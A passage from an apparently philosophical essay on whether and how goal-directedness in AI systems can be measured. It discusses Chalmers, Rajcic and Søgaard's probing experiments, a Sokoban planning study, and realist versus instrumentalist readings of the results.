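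Chalmers considers the objection that AI systems have no propositional attitudes because they have no minds. He answers that research of this kind may help settle whether they have minds. He also considers the objection that beliefs and desires are the wrong framework for explaining AI. He grants that psychological principles that hold for people may not hold for an AI system, but argues that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. Dennett made much the same point about brains when he denied that a neat pattern must come from a neat process.

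Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical about measuring goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal has no recognisable form. This result is a good reason to doubt that a probe for one network will work on another, but it doesn't count against the Sokoban study, which examined the activity of a single network during play and then altered it.

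### What realists and instrumentalists make of the results

Realists and instrumentalists can both accept much of this evidence, including that a system took the goal's option 95% of the time, that a mouse changed direction when the ice got worse, and that every model took fewer measurements in a larger task. The inner map should interest instrumentalists too, because knowing where the map places the goal makes it possible to predict some of the model's mistakes.

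Realists and instrumentalists disagree when two goals get the same score, as "get the coin" and "go right" would in CoinRun's training levels. An instrumentalist can use whichever goal is more convenient, while a realist will want to find out which is correct by intervening or looking inside the network.

Realists and instrumentalists also disagree about representations that a probe can read but that don't affect behaviour. A realist who requires a represented goal won't count such a representation as one. An instrumentalist can use it anyway if it helps to predict the system's next move, just as a barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. The Sokoban plans meet both standards, although an instrumentalist may call "plan" a convenient name for a state that researchers know how to alter.

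Rajcic and Søgaard think the measures support neither a realist nor a straightforward reading of the numbers. Every score depends on how someone has chosen to model the system, so they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The premise is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. A ship's speed also depends on whether it is measured relative to the water or the land, but once that is settled, everyone who measures it correctly will get the same answer. A mild realist can treat the scores the same way, as facts about how well a particular goal predicts particular choices. Such a realist has to give up the idea that a single number could measure how goal-directed a system is in general.
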